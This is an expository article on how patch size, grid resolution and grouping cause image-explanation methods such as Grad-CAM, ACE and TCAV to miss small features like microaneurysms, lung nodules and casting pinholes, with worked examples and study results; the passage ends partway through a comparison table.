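# Why explanation methods miss small image features, and how patch size changes the concepts they find

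## How images are divided before they are explained

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "diseased retina" or "cracked part". Explanation methods are designed to show what in the picture led to the answer. Some produce a heat map, which marks the regions of one image that most influenced the output. Others use concept extraction, which finds recurring visual patterns across many images, such as "crack" or "striped wing", that the network relies on. Both kinds of method have to divide the picture into units, and they can easily miss a feature much smaller than a unit.

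In eye screening, for example, the earliest visible sign of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a blood vessel. Microaneurysms define the "mild" grade on the usual clinical scale, yet they may be only a few pixels wide (Bragança, Caliari and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*), so a few dots can decide how an image is classified. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, trained networks to separate diseased from healthy retinas. They then used Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, on 49 diseased images that the network had classified correctly, and compared the heat maps with lesions that experts had outlined. The hottest point of the map never fell inside a microaneurysm. The Dice coefficient (twice the shared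 area divided by the sum of the two areas, so that 1 is a perfect match) averaged 0.025.

Small size can't fully explain why the maps did badly on microaneurysms. The network only had to tell disease from no disease, and all 49 images also contained haemorrhages and hard exudates (yellowish deposits), which could have been enough for the right answer. The maps did badly on those lesions too, and the hottest point fell inside a lesion of any kind in only 6 of the 49 images. Finding where the microaneurysms were lost requires following the image from the camera to the final score.

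### What a concept is and how methods extract it

Heat maps show where a network responds but not what it responds to. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found that in tests with users they helped expose simple biases but were of little use in complex cases. Concepts are an attempt to describe what the network responds to. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, define a concept as an abstract idea that a set of images represents through a shared meaning. Scratches, for instance, are one concept even though they take many forms. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, gave three requirements instead of an exact definition: each example should mean something on its own, the examples should resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and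 the concept should matter for the prediction. A single pixel usually means nothing on its own, which is one reason methods divide images into larger pieces.

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Cut patches out of many images of one class. Ghorbani and colleagues cut every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Encode each patch. The method resizes the patch to the network's input size, feeds it in and records the activations at a chosen layer, which form a long list of numbers. Patches that produce similar lists count as similar.
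3. Group the lists. Some methods sort them into clusters. Others look for a small set of components whose weighted sums reproduce all the lists, a task called dictionary learning. Fel shows that the various ways of extracting concepts, including CRAFT from the same thesis, all fit this description.
4. Score each group by its effect on the prediction.

For the scoring, both ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, and the later SPACE use a technique called TCAV. It trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random patches. The direction *v* at right angles to the dividing boundary then stands for the concept. For an image *x* with activations *f(x)*, the sensitivity is

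S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where *h* is the part of the network that turns activations into the score for the class. A positive value means that a small push of the activations towards the concept raises the class score. The concept's importance is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive, and a group of random patches should come out at about 0.5.

A feature must get through each of these steps to appear as a concept, and the encoding network has its own units.

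### Grids, receptive fields and tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. At intervals it merges neighbouring cells or moves the filter in larger steps, which shrinks the grid. In *Microaneurysm segmentation in early diabetic retinopathy*, Atada, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) built a lesion-outlining network that keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values at each such stage, so its grid shrinks from 256 cells on a side to 128, then 64, then 32. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, neighbouring cells of the last grid lie 32 pixels apart in the input image, according to the documentation of the *receptive field* software library. An input 224 pixels wide therefore produces a 7 by 7 grid. A heat map taken from that layer has 49 values, and stretching them to full size produces the smooth picture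 on the screen. In *PatchNet*, Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017) attribute the blur in such maps to this stretching.

Each cell depends on more of the image than the square beneath it. The area that can affect a cell is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out how to calculate it. In the notation of *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), the rule is

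r₍ₗ₋₁₎ = sₗ · rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ)

where *k* is the width of the filter at layer *l*, *s* is its step (the "stride"), and *r* is the width of the field. One starts with a single cell at the last layer and works backwards. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters with a step of 1 give widths of 3, 5 and finally 7 pixels, the case that *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses as its illustration. If the first layer moves in steps of 2 instead, the last calculation becomes 2 × 5 + 1, and the field is 11 pixels wide. For ResNet-50 the answer is 483 pixels. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so in principle every cell can depend on every pixel.

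In practice, a cell's value depends mostly on pixels near the centre of its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre along a bell curve. With *n* layers of *k*-by-*k* filters whose weights are all equal, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3-by-3 filters therefore have a receptive field 41 pixels wide but a standard deviation of only about 3.7 pixels. The width of the field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the width of the curve grows only with the square root of that number. Real networks depart from the assumptions of the proof, though Luo and colleagues measured nearly the same shape after adding the usual non-linear steps. A high value in a heat map cell is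 thus a fair hint about location, but its cause may lie outside the square of the image that the cell covers.

A vision transformer starts by dividing the image into fixed squares. It turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, then mixes information among all the tokens. The three transformers that Verma and colleagues compared use squares 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide, which produce 256, 196 and 49 tokens from an image 224 pixels wide. The grid keeps the same resolution through every layer, so the last block of the 14-pixel model still has 256 image tokens, which Verma and colleagues arranged as a 16-by-16 map to draw their heat maps. A token's numbers may preserve detail from inside its square, but that detail no longer has its own position in the grid.

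### One spot in units of different sizes

An explanation method can use the network's own units (grid cells or tokens) or divide the image into other units, such as superpixels, square crops or single pixels. Superpixels are irregular patches whose borders follow edges of colour or brightness. The method usually enlarges crops to the network's input size. Single pixels are the smallest possible units.

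Suppose a photograph is 896 pixels wide and contains a dark spot 12 pixels across. The network takes inputs 224 pixels wide, so software shrinks the photograph by a factor of four. The spot is then 3 pixels across and, treated as a square, covers 9 pixels.

| Unit in the 224-pixel image | Area in pixels | Share filled by the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1 | the spot covers 9 units |
| Token, 14 pixels wide | 196 | 4.6% |
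| Token, 16 pixels wide | 256 | 3.5% |
| Token or grid cell, 32 pixels wide | 1,024 | 0.9% |
| Superpixel, 50 to an image | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Crop, 64 pixels wide | 4,096 | 0.2% |

These shares assume that the spot lies wholly inside one unit. A spot on a border would be split between two or four units. The spot may also fill a larger share of a superpixel than the average suggests, since the superpixel's border can follow the spot's edge. The share measures only how much other material the explainer groups with the spot. A small share does not rule out detection, because a dark spot can change an activation strongly even at 1% of the area.

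The crop may be the best choice of the larger units, although it looks worst in the table. Enlarging it from 64 to 224 pixels makes the spot about 10 pixels wide, enough to fill about 43% of a 16-pixel token, but this does not restore the detail lost when the image was shrunk. If the explainer instead cut a 64-pixel crop from the original photograph, the spot would be 42 pixels wide and keep its detail. In both cases, the network receives the spot at a size that may never have appeared in its training data. Posada-Moreno and colleagues raise this objection for factory parts, where the size of a hole can determine whether it is a defect.

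PatchNet is a classifier that scores small patches of an image one by one and averages the scores. In 2017, Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote that its main limitation is that patch size "must be tuned based on the scale of features" in the data. If patches are too small, the network can learn little more than the area of a structure, and if they are too large, they mix several features together. In a test on 128-pixel-wide images of cell nuclei, increasing the patch size from 11 to 31 pixels raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.2% but made the heat maps less sharp. A conventional network with access to the whole image reached 90.5%. The PatchNet paper leaves the choice of patch size to people who know the subject.

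### Five points at which a small feature can be lost

Between the camera and the published explanation, a small feature can disappear at five points:

- the resizing of the input
- the network's own learning
- the explainer's choice of unit
- the grouping or averaging of units
- the score that researchers use to judge the explanation

The order matters, because no later step can recover what resizing has erased.

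The harm done by resizing depends on the task. In *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Bragança and colleagues warn that shrinking a whole retina photograph can erase lesions, while sampling patches at full resolution can miss rare ones. *Identifying the key components in ResNet-50 for diabetic retinopathy grading* (2021) measured how input size affects grading. Agreement with the reference grades, corrected for chance, was 0.639 with inputs 128 pixels wide, 0.744 at 256, 0.803 at 512 and 0.816 at 1,024. The last doubling of width quadrupled the computation but raised agreement by only 0.013. However, the grades depend on every kind of lesion, so this small gain does not show that microaneurysms were preserved at 512 pixels.

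A network can also receive a feature at full detail and fail to learn it. Atada and colleagues, who work for the company Forus Health, trained a network to outline microaneurysms in whole retina images, but it found none and had a Dice coefficient of 0. A second network, trained on patches 256 pixels wide, reached 0.769 on the same 100 test images. It also had a different design, but that design reached only 0.048 with whole images, so most of the improvement came from using patches. Microaneurysms made up about 60 times as large a share of the pixels in each training patch as in a whole image, so the network could no longer easily reach a low error by labelling everything as background. The study tested only the outlining of lesions. It did not test explanation methods or image classifiers, which have a different training target.

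If "microaneurysm" is missing from an explanation's list of concepts, the method may have lost it, or the network may never have used it, in which case the explanation is correct. *On the Robustness of Pretraining and Self-Supervision for a Deep Learning-based Analysis* (2021) compared networks that analyze retinal images and differed in their pretraining, the general training that comes before the medical task. With one kind of pretraining, the heat maps highlighted hard exudates and hardly any other lesion, while with another they highlighted several types. The heat-map method was the same throughout, so the difference most likely lay in the networks. Distinguishing a method that lost a feature from a network that never used it requires an experiment on the network itself, such as removing the feature from the image and checking whether the network's answer changes.

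Even when the network uses a small feature, an explanation method can hide it by dividing the image too coarsely. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) judged Grad-CAM too coarse to explain retina classification, but it relied on a few example images and was proposing a rival method. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), prominent objects dominate when concepts are sought in the whole image, and fine details are lost. That paper therefore splits the image and treats each patch as a separate image. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) tested ten heat-map methods on three retina networks. Grad-CAM on one of the networks matched the experts' markings best overall, but guided backpropagation, which assigns a value to every pixel, gave the best result for microaneurysms.

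Grouping makes rare features easy to miss, and small defects are often rare. ACE discards patches that resemble no cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van. The method removes it as unrelated to the class because there are too few examples to form a group. This is sensible for grass, but the method would also discard a hairline crack that occurs in three images out of a thousand, for the same reason.

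Averaging has a similar effect, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues calculated exactly for a simple case. Suppose every class 1 image has *a* ordinary patches and *b* patches with a telltale feature, with *a* larger than *b*, while class 0 images have only ordinary patches. After training, PatchNet gives a telltale patch a score of 1 and an ordinary patch a score of (*a* − *b*)/(2*a*). A class 1 image therefore averages exactly 1/2, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. If one patch in four is telltale, a class 0 image averages 1/3, well below 1/2. If only one in a hundred is, the class 0 average is 0.495, and the two classes are almost impossible to separate. The telltale patch still scores 1, so it stands out in the heat map even when ordinary patches dominate the average.

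Finally, a score can hide a failure or suggest one that didn't happen. The whole-image network of Atada and colleagues found no lesion but still labelled 99.79% of pixels correctly, because microaneurysms cover less than 0.1% of the image. In the retina images that Van Craenendonck and colleagues used, microaneurysms made up 1% of the lesion pixels that experts marked, while haemorrhages made up 47%. Microaneurysms would have barely affected a plain pixel count, so the team gave each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel.

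It is a mistake to expect a heat map to be more precise than the grid it is drawn from. Verma and colleagues drew their heat maps from a grid whose cells were 14 pixels wide. When such a grid is smoothly enlarged in the ordinary way, the hottest point lands near the centre of a cell, and a lesion one or two pixels across will seldom lie exactly there, even if the network relied on it. Van Craenendonck and colleagues used a coarser test. They laid a 10 by 10 grid over each image and measured what share of the heat map's 15 strongest cells were also among the 15 with the most lesion pixels. Picking cells at random would score about 0.15. When they scored each lesion type separately, without weights, the best combination of network and method reached 0.42 for microaneurysms, the highest score for any of the four types, and 0.29 for soft exudates, which are much larger.

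## Heat maps and small findings in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays allow an unusually careful test of heat maps on small findings, because two separate groups of radiologists outlined the same images. One group's outlines are treated as correct, and the other group's are scored against them in the same way as the heat maps, to show how well people do. Grad-CAM generally did best of the methods tested, though its heat maps are coarse.

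### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a five-step method designed to show which parts of an image raised a network's score for one class.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of map *k* in row *i* and column *j*.
2. For every cell, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). It measures how much the class score *y* would change if the cell's value rose slightly.
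3. Average the gradients over all *Z* cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Stretch L to the size of the image.

The map L is therefore only as fine as the layer's grid, which was 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. They chose the last convolutional layer because deep layers respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and the layers after it no longer keep track of position. Maps from shallower layers were worse at telling one class from another. They also noticed that the coarse grid loses detail. For a picture labelled "tiger cat", the map highlighted the cat but could not show that the stripes mattered, so they multiplied the map by the finer output of guided backpropagation. SPACE also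 uses Grad-CAM to select its patches, so the grid affects some concept methods too.

DenseNet-121, the network in most of the X-ray studies, averages each feature map over all its cells just before it computes the final score. In such a network, if one skips the step that removes negative values, the cells of L add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map therefore divides the score among the cells and is not independent evidence for it. As with PatchNet's averages, weak evidence in the other cells can outweigh the evidence from a nodule that lies inside a single cell.

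### Seven methods against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They tested the classifiers on 668 further X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in the test images, and their outlines served as the ground truth. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Researchers now call these images and outlines CheXlocalize.

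The team ran Grad-CAM and two other methods on three network architectures, and four more methods, including occlusion, on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally performed best, so the detailed comparison with radiologists uses that pair. To score a heat map, the team kept the area above a threshold and computed its intersection over union (IoU) with the ground truth. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The team also measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest pixel falls inside the ground-truth outline. For the hit rate, radiologists marked the single most representative point.

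Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 24.0% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Lung lesions, the category for nodules and masses, had the largest gap on both measures: 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. A radiologist who helped inspect the maps noted that the highlighted areas were often much larger than the finding and tended to merge separate findings into one area.

Saporta and colleagues then regressed IoU on the size and shape of each finding, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The coefficient for size was 0.566, so the fitted IoU rises by more than half its full range from the smallest findings to the largest. IoU was lower for elongated findings (−0.425) and for irregular ones that fill little of the rectangle around them (−0.256). The number of separate areas had no clear effect. Each regression used only one feature, so for a finding such as a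 catheter, which is both small in area and very elongated, the results don't show how much each property matters by itself.

The team suspected that the heat maps missed small findings because their grid was too coarse. They gave its size as 14 by 14 cells, which software must enlarge to cover an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 cm, so each cell spans nearly 3 cm, about the size of the largest lung nodules. Radiologists call anything over 3 cm a mass. The classifiers also received small images, only 320 pixels wide, in which a 1 cm nodule is about 8 pixels across.

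### Is the measure unfair to small findings?

Part of the result follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose a heat map marks a square 64 pixels wide, centred on a square lesion 20 pixels wide. If the hottest pixel is in the middle, the map counts as a hit, but its IoU is only 400/4,096, or about 0.10. The same margin of 22 pixels on each side would give an IoU of 0.67 around a lesion 200 pixels wide.

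Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, gives the general rule that a region ρ times as large as its target cannot have an IoU above 1/ρ, however well placed it is. Qiu worked mainly with ChestX-ray14, another public collection, in which radiologists drew boxes around findings. Grad-CAM's boxes had a median area 2.80 times that of the radiologists' boxes, which typically limits the IoU to 0.36.

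Excess size is only part of the problem, though. Qiu raised the threshold for drawing boxes until Grad-CAM's median box was only 1.36 times too large. The share of findings with an IoU of at least 0.1 barely changed (56.9% to 57.8%), and the share that reached 0.5 fell from 12.3% to 5.3%. If the maps had been well centred but too wide, tighter boxes should have helped much more.

The hit rate does not penalise excess size, but it favours large targets because a random point is more likely to fall inside them. Qiu measured the role of luck by moving each predicted box elsewhere in the image. For enlarged hearts, which are big and always in much the same place, a box in a fixed position passed the loosest test every time under class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM. For nodules, only about 13% of Grad-CAM's boxes passed, but in the 7 to 10 cases per training run where the original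 box and the moved box gave different results, it was always the original that passed. Heat maps can therefore score very low on small findings and still contain some real information about where they are.

Comparing Grad-CAM with radiologists partly corrects for the unfairness of scoring small targets. The radiologists outlined the same small lesions and were scored with the same formula, so a penalty that comes purely from target size lowers both results. Saporta and colleagues still found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists widened for findings that were smaller, more elongated or more irregular, in both IoU and hit rate.

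The percentages still need care because they depend on the starting score. A loss of 0.15 is a 75% loss from an IoU of 0.20 but only a 21% loss from 0.72, the radiologists' best average. However, Grad-CAM does badly on lung lesions in absolute terms too. The radiologists' hit rate for them was 0.85, and a shortfall of 65.9% leaves Grad-CAM at about 0.29. The small number of cases makes the size of this shortfall less certain than its direction. Its 95% interval runs from 35.3% to 91.7%, and Chapagai and colleagues, who used 720 X-rays from the same source, had only ten with a lung lesion.

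The two groups of radiologists also drew outlines of different sizes. Qiu found that the benchmark outlines had a median area only 0.68 times that of the ground truth, which by the same rule limits the benchmark radiologists' IoU. This may explain two exceptions in the results, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), on which Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the benchmark. For consolidation, it was 128.1% higher. Both findings can be broad with vague edges, and a large smooth area may well overlap a generous outline better than a tight outline does. By hit rate, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any of the ten findings.

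### Is the network or the map at fault?

As with the retina images, a poor score may mean that the network never relied on the finding or that the map showed it in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues add that both problems may occur at once. They cannot distinguish these cases with their data, and they advise against using heat maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of an image.

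The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes, catheters and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, which is the chance that a random X-ray with a device gets a higher score than a random one without. Yet the IoU of its maps was only 0.163. A correct map could still have a low IoU, because a network can recognise a tube from a short stretch of it, while the radiologists outlined the whole length. But the hit rate, which does not require full coverage, was also low, at 0.355. Either the maps missed the thin tubes or the network relied on something that often accompanies them, possibly ECG wires, which the radiologists were told not to outline.

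*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that removes much of this uncertainty. It divides each 512-pixel-wide X-ray into 64 patches, each 64 pixels wide. Like the earlier PatchNet, it scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's score. The heat map consists of these patch scores. Shifting the image by a few pixels at a time and averaging the maps locates features more finely than one patch allows, but halving the step quadruples the number of patches to compute. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the classifier's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to the whole image. The table gives hit rates for some of the findings, with Grad-CAM applied to the whole-image network.

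| Finding | Grad-CAM | Separate patches | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

The gains are largest for small or thin findings. Few X-rays show a lung lesion or a pneumothorax, and the two methods' intervals overlap for lung lesions, but the result for support devices is reliable. Separate patches did worse on the enlarged heart, which is much wider than a patch. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, also had a higher IoU on correctly classified cases, 0.238 against 0.164.

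Because the map shows the network's own calculation, some of the remaining misses probably reflect what the network relied on. In one X-ray that the networks wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, the patch map and three other kinds of heat map all highlighted a chest tube, which is the treatment for pneumothorax. A scorer would count that as a miss, although it is information a user needs. The design cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, whose signs include an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs. In their tests, pneumonia was easier to classify with larger patches.

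Other researchers, as in *CLARiTy* and *DD-CAM*, have kept the whole image and changed how they extract the location. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a vision transformer that learns to mark findings without Grad-CAM. The model located 15.4% of nodules with an IoU of at least 0.5 when its inputs were 224 pixels wide, and 23.1% when they were 512 pixels wide. No other method in the comparison exceeded 1.3%.

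The finer input helped, as expected for the smallest findings. *DD-CAM* (2026) searches for the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the network's decision and draws a heat map from those alone. Its IoU on ChestX-ray14 was 0.263, 4.4 times that of Grad-CAM, but it still stretches a coarse grid to the size of the image.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a misplaced heat map can warn of a wrong diagnosis, using 303,768 decisions per network on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. On CheXlocalize findings, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The team also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector that used the network's confidence raised the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011. Because the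 measure treats the chest as a whole, the result does not show whether a map that marked small lesions precisely would be more useful.

### When one lesion can stand in for another

Occlusion covers part of the image with a plain square, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then moves the square and repeats. The square's size doesn't depend on the network's grid, so it can be as small as the user likes, though smaller squares require more runs. When a disease appears in many places at once, however, covering one of them with a small square may barely lower the score, because the network can still see the others.

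In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, Toda and Okura (2019) trained a network on photographs of single leaves, and it identified the crop and disease correctly in 97.15% of test images. Occlusion marked the lesion on a corn leaf that had one conspicuous lesion, but it failed to mark the lesions on potato and strawberry leaves that had many. The network had learned to identify the disease, which did not require counting lesions, so the ones left uncovered were enough for a correct answer.

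A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a healthy leaf has a raw score of −3, each lesion adds 6, and the logistic function converts the total to a probability of disease. With one lesion, the probability is 0.95, and covering the lesion reduces it to 0.05. With five lesions, covering one changes the probability by less than a billionth, although each lesion still adds 6 to the raw score. Recording the raw score would solve the problem in this model, but not in a network that responds only to the most conspicuous lesion.

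LIME, a related method, covers many combinations of superpixels to estimate how much each superpixel contributes. On the same leaves, it found clustered and larger lesions but missed small or sparse ones. Grad-CAM was again limited by its grid. Its map from the last layer, which was 7 by 7, highlighted the whole leaf, while maps from shallower layers marked the lesions better. Toda and Okura judged the maps by eye on one leaf for each of three diseases, which is weak evidence. But when they removed the deeper layers and retrained the end of the network, accuracy stayed at 97.14%. The shallower layers evidently held enough information for the diagnosis, which makes their maps more believable.

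For scattered lesions, another remedy is making a separate map for each one. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, did this for brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, who averaged around 50 lesions each. Their networks outline lesions instead of naming a disease, so every lesion has its own outputs. The team computed how strongly each point in the scan affected the outputs inside one chosen lesion. Averaging these effects over the lesion made large lesions look unimportant, because most pairs of points in them are far apart. The team therefore kept the strongest effect, positive or negative, and averaged only over 50 slightly noisy copies of the scan.

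The resulting maps also contained traces of lesions the network had failed to outline. The median peak value was 1.20 for missed lesions, 2.00 for correctly outlined ones and 0.47 for areas without a lesion. However, making a map for a missed lesion requires someone to specify its location first.

Spagnolo and colleagues also measured how much surrounding tissue the networks needed to detect a lesion. They blanked out everything except one lesion, then restored the tissue around it step by step. The lesions were about 6 mm across, assuming they were round. Two of the three networks needed 7 mm of surrounding tissue to detect every lesion, and the third needed 13 mm. An explanation that marks only the lesion would therefore leave out part of what the network needs, even if it exactly matched an expert's outline.

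### Finer maps for three-dimensional scans

In three-dimensional scans, a heat map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a three-dimensional ResNet, explained with Grad-CAM, with the Medical Slice Transformer on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. The Medical Slice Transformer encodes each slice with a vision transformer and combines the encodings with a second transformer. Its heat map multiplies the attention weights for the slices by those for the patches within each slice. A radiologist rated 50 maps per network for each type of scan, without knowing which network had produced them.

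None of the 150 Grad-CAM maps pointed accurately to the core of the lesion, though 37 highlighted the right slice. The Medical Slice Transformer found the core in 57 cases and the slice in 136. It found the core in 26 of 50 breast cases and 28 of 50 lung cases. On the knee, where the task was to find tears in a thin pad of cartilage, it found the right slice 47 times but the core only 3 times.

The comparison changed both the network and the explanation method, so it does not show which made the difference. On the knee, the ResNet was also a much weaker classifier, with an AUROC of 0.69 against the other network's 0.85, and its maps may have been poor because it had not learned to recognise the tears. The ratings came from one radiologist, and the team did not measure IoU.

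*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of detail through a network that distinguishes two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, in MRI scans resized to 128 points on each side. After the first stage, the network represents the scan as a grid with 32 cells on each side. Later stages shrink the grid to 16, 8 and finally 4 cells on each side. A cell in the last grid is 32 points wide, about as large as an average tumour.

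To recover the detail, the team trained a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the scan from the last stage, using the earlier ones as well. They applied Grad-CAM at the end of the decoder, where the grid has full resolution. The hottest point fell inside the tumour in 80.2% of cases, compared with 21.9%, 6.4% and 13.1% for ordinary Grad-CAM at the first three stages. A random point would fall there about 1.8% of the time. The shallower layers, which helped on leaves, were of little use for finding the tumour. The team did not report a hit rate for ordinary Grad-CAM at the last stage.

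Most of the decoder's precision comes from the first stage. The hit rate fell to 8.6% when the team cut the connection from that stage to the decoder, but only to 71.7% when they removed the last stage instead. Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the score for the diagnosis, but the decoder map starts from the rebuilt scan, so it may mark features that stand out in the scan whether or not the classifier used them.

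Pagonis and colleagues checked this by taking the tenth of the scan with the highest values on each map and replacing it with average values. They measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, then subtracted the fall from hiding random points. The resulting drop was 0.217 for the decoder map and 0.291 for the second-stage map, but the difference was not statistically significant. For meningiomas alone, the decoder map did clearly better, with a drop of 0.309 against roughly zero for the others. The second-stage map did well overall even though its hottest point lay inside the tumour in only 6.4% of cases. One likely reason is that a tenth of the scan is more than five times the volume of an average tumour, so the hidden area can cover the tumour even when the hottest point lies elsewhere.

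## Pinholes and cracks in factory parts

Factories use image classifiers to separate sound parts from defective ones. The camera usually stands at a fixed distance, so a hole's size in pixels can help distinguish a designed hole from a pinhole, a tiny pore that can weaken the metal. Posada-Moreno and colleagues developed SPACE for such images. They argued that ACE, the older method of Ghorbani and colleagues, loses size information when it enlarges patches, and that it damages cracks when it cuts along their edges. SPACE follows the same general plan as ACE, so one can compare the two step by step.

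### How ACE turns patches into concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tried ACE on Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 classes and took 50 images from each. ACE uses an algorithm called SLIC to divide each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, which gives 145 patches per image and 7,250 per class.

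The network accepts only rectangular images of one size, so ACE has to fill the space around each superpixel. It uses a grey of 117.5 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a value the network treats as zero. It then enlarges the patch to the full input size, even if this changes the patch's proportions.

K-means sorts the patches into 25 clusters by their activations at a late layer. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until the clusters barely change. ACE keeps the 40 patches nearest each centre as examples and drops clusters that are too rare. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster if its patches come from at least 26 images, if it has more than 50 patches from at least 13 images, or if it has more than 100 patches.

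If every image contains one pinhole, and SLIC gives it its own superpixel only at the finest resolution, pinholes make up 50 of the 7,250 patches, or 0.7%. They come from enough images that a cluster of them would be kept, but k-means uses only 25 centres, and such a small group could easily end up inside a larger cluster of plain metal.

ACE worked well on everyday photographs. Thirty people were asked to spot the odd one out among six image segments, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with human-labelled ones. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images, the network got more than 80% of its previously correct answers wrong. They used the same three resolutions for every class and left tuning them to future work, noting that a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

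They also warned that their way of measuring similarity works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportions. One of their examples is a concept that contains two car windows, one twice as big as the other. Treating the two windows as the same thing helps in recognising cars, but an inspector who has to distinguish a pinhole from a drilled hole needs a method that separates features by size.

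### How TCAV scores a concept

Both ACE and SPACE leave the scoring to TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed for concepts that a person defines with example images. With S(x) for the sensitivity defined earlier, the score of a concept *C* for a class *k* with images *Xₖ* is

TCAV(C, k) = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score in every image. A score of 0 means that the step never raises the class score and usually lowers it every time, so the concept may still be relevant. Any set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

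The result depends only on the sign of S(x). It would be 1.0 if a step towards "pinhole" raised the score of every defective casting, whether by a thousandth or by a large amount.

This test can detect tiny features. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, using example images for each clinical sign, and microaneurysms scored highly for the mild grade. So if ACE gives a small defect a poor score, the cause may well be how it prepares the examples.

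### What enlargement does to a pinhole

The casting photographs in the SPACE study are 900 pixels wide, and a pinhole in an image of that size might be 6 pixels across. If the network accepts the image at full size and SLIC divides it into *n* superpixels of equal area, each superpixel is about 900/√n pixels wide, so ACE has to enlarge it about √n times to fill the frame. SPACE instead cuts the image into equal squares and repeats each square at its original size until it fills the frame.

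| Method and number of patches | Patch width | Enlargement | Pinhole width at the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 15 | 232 pixels | 3.9 times | 23 pixels |
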